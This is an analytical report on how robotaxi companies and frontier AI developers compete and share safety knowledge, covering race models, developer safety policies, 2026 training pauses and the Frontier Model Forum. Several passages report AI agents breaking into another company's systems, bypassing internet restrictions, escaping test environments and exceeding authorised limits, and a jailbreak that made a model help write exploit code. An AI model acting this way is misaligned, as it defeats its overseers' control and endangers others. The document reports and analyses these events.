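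Waymo would have grown even if Cruise had not failed, so it is impossible to say how many of these rides it gained as a result. Some people in San Francisco who would have called a Cruise taxi must have used Waymo instead. General Motors' share price doesn't help show who bore the losses, because the company also reported its quarterly results and faced a widening strike on the day of the suspension.

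The accident did not noticeably increase public fear either. AAA's figure was 68 percent in early 2023, 66 percent a year later and 61 percent in 2025. Opinion apparently improved even in San Francisco, where the taxis operated. In polls by GrowSF, a political group friendly to the technology industry, support for robotaxis rose from under half of the city's voters in 2023 to about two thirds in 2025, by which time many of them had ridden in a Waymo.

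Cruise was a core member of the AVSC when the accident happened. The consortium had no inspectors and no power over what members told their regulators. In the nuclear industry, INPO was eventually able to expose the managers of Peach Bottom because it had inspected the plant. Torc and Zoox had just joined the AVSC when its *Consortium Works to Advance Safer Testing, Development, and Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (2023) appeared, five weeks after the accident. So Cruise's troubles did not deter rivals from joint work, at least on these undemanding terms.

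### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Waymo now has the most to lose. It operated in five cities in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), and in 15 metropolitan areas a year later, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Waymo claims that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. It has still had trouble correcting particular faults.

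Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. By December 2025, the school district in Austin had counted 20 times that a Waymo car illegally passed one. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and that Waymo refused. The company instead updated its software and recalled about 3,000 vehicles.

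The problem continued after the update. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Later that month a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had come after Waymo said its software fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

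Waymo's cars also had difficulty with roadworks. The company stopped using freeways in May after cars entered closed construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It returned to freeways in July and expanded its California service in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another construction zone, south of San Francisco. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

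The DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". The company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). It still carries passengers on ordinary streets. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

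Waymo's crash totals and crash rates can give opposite impressions. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) counts 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California from the start of the year to 19 November, 536 of them involving Waymo. But Waymo has by far the largest robotaxi service. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year, while federal data showed its crash rate per million miles falling. The rate can fall while crashes increase if mileage grows faster.

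Tesla has had a different dispute with regulators. On 3 September 2026, it began carrying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla had certified that the cars met all applicable federal safety standards. The agency wants to know how far that certification depended on Tesla's own decision that certain standards did not apply.

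Amazon's subsidiary Zoox also builds taxis without manual controls, but NHTSA had granted it an exemption the month before, allowing it to charge for rides in Las Vegas. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) adds that NHTSA is rewriting its standards to remove what it considers unnecessary barriers to such vehicles. Tesla's rivals will have less reason to wait for an exemption before they launch if its approach succeeds, and may have their own certificates examined more closely by the agency if it fails.

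### Who paid for the failures

The companies that failed suffered most of the harm. Uber and Cruise both lost permission to operate and eventually left the business. Uber's crash in Tempe also did some harm to rivals, because public fear increased and a few of them paused their tests, but the harm was mostly brief. There is little sign that Cruise's accident harmed other companies, and Waymo probably gained from it.

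Waymo's own setbacks have so far followed the same pattern. Zoox received its exemption about two months after Waymo's June recall. The DMV's freeway ban applies only to Waymo. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks for the same freeways, plans to add 200 trucks by the end of 2026. Some critics do criticize the whole industry. In *California to Waymo*, the head of a truckers' association complains that the industry resists even minimal transparency. But his members compete with driverless trucks, and regulators have not adopted his view.

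Shared reputation was stronger in the nuclear and chemical industries partly because outsiders found it hard to tell one company from another. California gives each autonomous vehicle developer its own permits and can restrict them separately. Crash reports and the taxis themselves carry the company's name. If Waymo cars repeatedly drive into roadworks, a regulator can ban Waymo from freeways without deciding whether Zoox is safe. This is fairer to careful companies and gives each of them a strong reason to avoid its own accidents, but it weakens their reason to help a careless rival.

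The accidents were also small compared with Bhopal or Three Mile Island. Each injured or killed one person, and investigators identified mistakes made largely by one company. An error that made thousands of cars fail at once might frighten people away from all robotaxis, particularly if several companies used the same sensors or software. Nothing that has happened so far rules this out. Nuclear utilities, too, did not see an accident at one company as a threat to them all until Three Mile Island.

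Waymo's loss from Cruise's failure may well have been below the 5 percent at which sharing became worthwhile in the earlier illustration, and Waymo may even have gained. If so, it would make commercial sense for a developer to help write advice on training test drivers, which reassures the public at little cost, but to withhold recordings that a rival could use to train its cars to recognise a person lying in the road.

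## The race between frontier AI developers

Robotaxi companies compete city by city, and a company that reaches Phoenix second can still do good business there. Frontier AI developers may be competing for something harder to divide. If the first to build a far more capable system could keep its lead permanently, a small delay might hurt a developer more than an accident at any rival would.

In the earlier illustration, firm A gained 5 by giving its safety technique to firm B, because it saved 6 on average and paid 1. If being first also wins a prize worth 10,000, sharing can leave A worse off. Suppose sharing lowers A's chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because B spends less time correcting faults. A then loses 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 on average, which turns its gain of 5 into a loss of 5. A gains by sharing only if its chance falls by less than 0.05 percentage points, and nobody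 could estimate the effect that precisely.

However, B gains whatever A loses in the race, so the two firms together still gain 25, and B could pay A up to 30 for the technique without ending up worse off. If B instead gives A an equally useful technique in return, the effects on the race cancel out and each firm gains 25. A race therefore discourages gifts of safety research much more than it discourages exchanges between well-matched rivals.

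### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

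A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. The maximum capability *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, the teams are so close in capability that a little corner-cutting decides the race.

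Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because its own success is worth *e* more than its rival's, and the winner succeeds with probability *s*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

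(*ε*/*µ*) × *s* × *e* = *ε*/2, which gives *s* = *µ*/(2*e*)

If *µ* is 2*e* or more, both teams take full precautions. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses *s* = ½, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both had taken full precautions, each would still have won half the time and doubled its expected payoff.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, and faces one rival chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the second-place team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is now the leader's safety level. This isn't worth doing as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*. A smaller gap therefore makes the race more dangerous.

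The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility between teams increases the danger in every column of the table. Adding teams usually increases it too, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by taking risks. The exception to this effect of adding teams is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many competitors.

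Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is always safest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals, because they then can't tell when taking a risk would benefit them. They suggest that teams could reduce hostility by sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing on common aims.

The model gives little reason to expect that a shared reputation will stop developers from racing. In the model, a disaster hurts every team equally, so each team depends on the others' safety even more than the nuclear utilities did. The teams still cut corners when the prize for being first is large enough.

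The model is more encouraging about shared safety research, although the paper does not discuss this. Suppose a new method halves how much any given precaution slows a team down, and both teams have it. This has the same effect as doubling *µ*. For two teams with *e* = 1, doubling *µ* from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of disaster from 50 percent to zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The probability falls from 67 percent to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and from 67 percent to 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. But a team that kept the method to itself could take the same precautions as before and go faster, so the race also gives it a reason not to share.

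### Later models

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask separately when safe development would be best for the developers in a race as a group, and when it would spread as developers copied whatever had worked for others. A race needs correcting only where the answers differ. If a shortcut is hardly dangerous, the group loses little when everyone takes it. Few developers will copy a shortcut that usually ruins whoever takes it. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Han and colleagues also consider disasters that harm only the careless developer, and the chance that others discover the shortcut.

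The more recent *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or stop at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety.

As a simplified case, suppose that two evenly matched firms can increase their profits by 10 percent a year by racing, and that safety research advances at 60 percent of racing speed. If both slow down to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 6 percent a year. They give up 4 percentage points of growth, so slowing down together is better for both if racing carries a risk of disaster above 4 percent a year. If safety research speeds up to 80 percent of racing speed, that threshold falls to 2 percent.

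Two competing firms can both be better off slowing down, even if neither trusts the other to do so. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms always race when the danger is low. When it is high, it is stable for both to hold back but not for both to race. In between, either outcome can last, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, which is an argument for sharing safety research, but no rate of progress is enough by itself to rule out a race.

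Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so knowing more about each other only helps them take risks. Firms that watch each other for years can use that knowledge to check that a rival is holding back. Real developers interact repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably fits them better, unless a race is about to end.

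Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify a race among three developers through a final period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they would finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference to the prize, and the rest to each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25 percent, the prize's share falls to 44 percent.

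These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted how strongly the developers respond to the prize until they raced at that speed. The model therefore assumes a race and cannot show that one exists. It is more useful for comparing remedies. In it, when one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only partway. But if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete and also helps foreign rivals.

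In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race by pairing volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with language models as players, gives the payoffs. A safe player earned 1.0 in a round if the other player was also safe and 0.6 if not, while an unsafe player earned 2.4 or 2.0, respectively. Unsafe choices also built up a risk that could hurt the player later.

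Volunteers tended to choose unsafe development when they fell behind, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that weaker teams take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had also expected the level of risk to matter, but their data did not support this. That finding is in tension with Fudenberg and Koh's view that enough danger will make rivals hold back, though the volunteers had little at stake compared with a company that might lose its business.

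All these results assume that precautions slow development and that being first brings a reward the second firm cannot soon take away. Whether rivals can restrain each other then depends on how dangerous racing is to the firms themselves and on whether each can see what the others are doing. None of the models includes customers who prefer safer products.

### What developers' policies say about rivals

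OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the safeguards that dangerous models need. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and remains more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that its own caution achieves less once another developer has made the world more dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

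The race in the models begins this way, with each team cutting back on safety in response to another. But OpenAI's last condition limits the damage. If every developer followed the same rule, none could become less careful than the rest, so nobody would start the decline. If one developer does not follow it, the others may reduce their safeguards almost to that developer's level.

Anthropic's change went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead." In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls this a collective action problem.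 It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It adds that this has not happened yet.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a company could not on its own achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection against theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services.

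In place of the old pledge, Anthropic made commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will match their safety or delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a release.

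The first of these resembles Fudenberg and Koh's account of restraint, in which the leading firm stops when it is too far ahead of safety and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. The last is the most relevant to shared research, because a developer that publishes a cheap and effective safeguard can expect Anthropic to try to match it. All three depend on reliable evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits it will often have too little. Developers would therefore strengthen these commitments by letting others check their safety work.

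Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises people had relied on, which made future trust and coordination harder. He does credit Anthropic with saying in advance that it would do so. In Askell and colleagues' inequality, a broken promise lowers *p*, the probability that a rival expects cooperation. Anthropic might answer that a pledge it could not keep would eventually have lowered *p* even more.

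Both policies show that developers expect competition to weaken their safeguards. They are weaker evidence that competition has already weakened them. Anthropic also says in its policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers have held back several times since then. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI suspended some of the training that prepares its models for release. It announced a two-week pause on 18 August and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

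In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company then stopped other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

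Anthropic announced more delays on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards. It also moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It will use the extra six weeks to assign technical staff to safety work and improve its defences against theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the six-week delay was a precaution and not a response to any particular danger.

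These decisions are evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which no developer dares to stop unless all the others do. OpenAI gave up a release that its rivals could have used to get ahead, and the two companies had no binding agreement.

But most of the pauses followed a failure in the company's own systems. A developer that cannot control its agents risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so it has good reason to pause regardless of what its rivals do. Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams usually take some care for their own sake. The two companies' August pauses were also short and overlapped, so neither lost much ground to the other. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra more easily because it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only that month.

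Anthropic's November training delay is harder to explain this way, since by Amodei's account nothing had gone wrong. He also admitted that holding back models had been costly. Accepting such costs gives rivals better evidence of a company's intentions than publishing a policy document does. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, thinks that Amodei wanted to nudge other developers towards a larger halt, but does not intend to wait while they overtake him. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October the company had announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027. Anthropic's response if no other developer slows down will be a better test of the models of the race than the delay was.

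*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, jumped on the news. If investors had expected the six-week delay to lose Anthropic a lasting advantage, the shares should have fallen. But one day's movement in a newly listed company's shares is weak evidence. The market was volatile at the time, and investors may have been relieved that the news was no worse.

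### Whether developers already have reason enough

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, believes that developers already have enough reason to be careful. In September 2026 he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

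The pauses give this view some support. But Johnson notes that models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their test environments that summer, so the existing incentives had not been strong enough to prevent the escapes. These incentives may work better after a failure than before one. They also reflect only what the developer stands to lose, and a catastrophe could harm other people far more. Zuckerberg has an interest in thinking a common rule unnecessary, because he would have to slow down under any such rule.

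In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes a different argument that competition is useful. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a developer publishes its safety methods and adopts responsible practices, and others copy them to avoid losing employees and customers. When a new recruit mentions a practice that attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them about it.

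If Amodei is right, precautions do not always slow a developer down, because they help it hire people who would make it faster. None of the race models includes this effect on hiring. However, the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's recruiting, and Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real." He also acknowledges that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field.

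### Whether being first lasts

Askell and colleagues assumed that the first developer would gain at least a moderate lasting advantage. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has some evidence on this from an index that combines many test results into a single measure of each language model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Epoch found that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median leading model held it for about seven weeks.

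Technical leads have been brief. Even developers that never take the lead do not stay far behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A developer with a brief lead has less to lose by sharing research.

The count seems to be by model, though, so it may include cases where a developer overtook its own earlier model. Test scores are also weak evidence about customers, who may stay with a developer whose model is no longer the best. And the pauses are long relative to the seven weeks a typical model stays at the front, with Anthropic's training delay lasting six weeks.

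A race can still be unsafe when the lead changes often. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know each other's capabilities take the fewest precautions when those capabilities are close. A developer may think it has no lasting lead to protect and still fear that a week of extra tests will let a rival pass.

The past may also be a poor guide if AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI. In Gan's scenario, developers at full speed take about 15 months to cover the first half of the remaining distance and only three months to cover the second. A seven-week lead would then be more than half of those three months. If the winner could also use its system to stay ahead, the prize might be as large as Armstrong and colleagues assume. The evidence so far suggests a modest advantage, and the case for a decisive one rests on forecasts because nobody has observed such a race. Developers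 who believe the forecasts still have reason to race.

### Safety methods that improve the product

How much a developer loses by sharing a method also depends on how much the method improves a rival's product. A test for dangerous behaviour does little to make a rival's model more useful, but a method of training a model to do what people want also makes it a better product.

The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which now compete fiercely, published an early version together in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Five years later, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human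 Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from a model more than 100 times its size. The method became a standard part of building chatbots.

A developer that gave away a discovery this useful today could easily reduce its chance of winning by more than 0.05 percentage points, which was enough to cancel firm A's gain.

Even a method that only prevents harm can speed up a rival that takes safety seriously. Anthropic held back new models in November because its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse, were not yet good enough. A competitor that gave it better classifiers would have helped it release those models sooner. The more strictly a developer refuses to release models without adequate safeguards, the more a rival helps it compete by sharing them. Two developers waiting on different safeguards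 could still exchange them, so that both would reach the market sooner and neither would fall behind.

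## What frontier AI developers share now

Six frontier developers have had a formal arrangement for exchanging safety knowledge since March 2025. It runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, and developers publish some of their safety research for anyone to use.

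### The Forum and its research fund

The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in one financial year and $3 million in the next. Each member has a seat on the board. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

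The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in late 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second-round recipients were chosen from more than 100 applicants. The recipients include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and Morgan State University, which is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

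One grantee, SecureBio, produced the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in laboratory work on viruses. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help someone make a bacterial weapon. The Forum was still reviewing whether publishing them would be dangerous.

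Research like this is close to a public good. The Forum names only its four founders as corporate supporters of the fund, so Amazon and Meta may be benefiting without contributing, and developers outside the Forum can do the same. The founders paid anyway, as DuPont did for Responsible Care. But grants in the two rounds averaged only about $400,000, and philanthropists provided part of the money, so the fund is weak evidence that competitors will pay for public goods on a large scale.

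The AI Safety Fund also limited its first round of grants to research on versions of models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Grantees could not use the money to look for dangers in models that developers were preparing to release.

### How the sharing agreement works

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the arrangement that all the members signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

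- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak, which is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards
- threats, such as evidence of who is trying to break into a model or manipulate it, and how
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, attack computer networks or act without human control

Suppose a researcher at Google finds a prompt that makes the company's model explain how to attack a power station. Google can send it to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum through the Forum's confidential channel. Those members can then try it on their own models, train the models to refuse, and add it to their standard tests. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of this kind, all for safety or security. Members may not use what they receive to make their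 products more capable.

The agreement leaves out most of what a competitor would like to know, such as how a company designs and trains its models. It also leaves out everyday faults, such as bad financial advice from a chatbot, because the Forum wanted to focus on the most serious dangers. Sharing is voluntary, so a member can keep a discovery to itself.

Jailbreaks are well suited to sharing between AI developers because the same technique often works on several companies' models, and a rival that receives one learns what to block without learning much about how the sender built its model. A similar proposal would have robotaxi companies share descriptions of dangerous situations but keep their recordings private.

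Information about capabilities of concern is harder to share, because a company that warns its rivals about what an unreleased model can do also shows them how far ahead it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that knowledge makes restraint easier, but a developer that hopes to surprise its competitors will be reluctant to reveal it.

### What the members claim to have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Three months later the Forum said the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. The Forum also used the information-sharing agreement to develop tests and guidance for handling prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

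Neither document gives a number or an example. An outsider cannot tell how many jailbreaks the members exchanged, whether one company supplied most of them, or whether any member withheld the most serious ones. The improvements may be real, but only the Forum and its members can check, and they have an interest in a favourable account. The Forum could publish a count without giving criminals a list of working jailbreaks to use.

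Aviation handles this better because the FAA publishes how many flight records airlines have pooled and gives examples of what they revealed. INPO is more secretive, but its own inspectors visit the plants. The Forum mostly has to rely on what its members choose to send.

The information is therefore a club good, and members have the same reason to contribute as airlines do. Secrecy also keeps the jailbreaks away from attackers. But if a technique works on a model from a company outside the Forum, that company may not hear of it, and neither will the people the model could harm. The Forum planned to address part of this problem by sharing information with other frontier developers in a trial.

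### Sharing with rivals and reporting to government

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information continually and in several directions to learn from one another. A company reports an incident to a public authority after something has gone wrong, usually because the law requires it. The brief treats incident response, the work of containing and repairing the damage, as a separate task because a regulator that receives reports may not be able to act on them.

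The brief argues that near misses and minor faults should mainly be shared voluntarily, because a legal duty to report every one would overwhelm the regulator with trivial cases. NHTSA's crash-reporting order leaves out near misses, which shows the drawback of relying only on mandatory reporting.

The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report. The FAA gave confidential reporting to NASA for much the same reason, though NASA still tells the authorities about accidents and crimes. The Forum's nine permitted uses do not include notifying a government about another member's problem, but the Forum says it is exploring ways to share with governments. Until it finds one, its channel mainly protects the public by helping companies correct their own models.

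### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon took its concerns about a model made by Anthropic, another member of the Forum, directly to the government. Anthropic had released the model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. After the release, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

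According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted them that night or the next morning. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

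People close to the events disagree about whether the danger justified the government's response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the research, thought the response was far out of proportion. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

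The Forum's agreement covers jailbreaks, but neither account mentions the Forum's channel. If Amazon used the channel, that did not settle the matter. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so this was not simply one competitor attacking another. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

The episode could make members share less, because a company that tells its rivals about a weakness in its model now knows that one of them could report a similar discovery to the US government and get the model taken off the market within a day. It could also make them share more, because a company that receives a private warning now has a much stronger reason to act on it.

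The companies' next step was to try to agree on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic started work on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a version that closely follows Anthropic's proposal. It asks four questions about a jailbreak that could help with cyberattacks:

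- How much can an attacker do with it that existing tools do not already allow?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How easily can somebody turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can somebody discover it?

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models offered the same help. An assessor who distrusted those tests might score it higher. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which is important when the company that found a jailbreak and the company that must fix it have different interests.

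The Forum's announcement quotes executives from five of the six members praising the scale, but nobody from Meta. Unlike the jailbreaks themselves, the scale is a public good, which the Forum published and opened to comments from anyone until 21 December 2026. The members gave up little competitive advantage by publishing it, since a scale for rating jailbreaks does not help a rival build a better model.

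### The campaign against copying

Developers have also used the Forum's channel to protect their revenue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the channel to detect what they call adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a new model on an older one's answers, which gives it many of the older model's abilities at much lower cost. Companies often do this with their own models, and it becomes adversarial when someone does it to another company's model without permission.

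There is a safety argument for stopping adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. In his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said that the danger grows when somebody releases the copy openly, because criminals can then use it without any safeguards. He also argued that hostile governments could use copied models to attack the United States.

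But the companies also have a lot of money at stake. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that American officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs the companies billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI, which confirmed that it was taking part, had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek in a memo to Congress of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American companies. Such free riding would have hurt OpenAI's business even if DeepSeek's models were perfectly safe.

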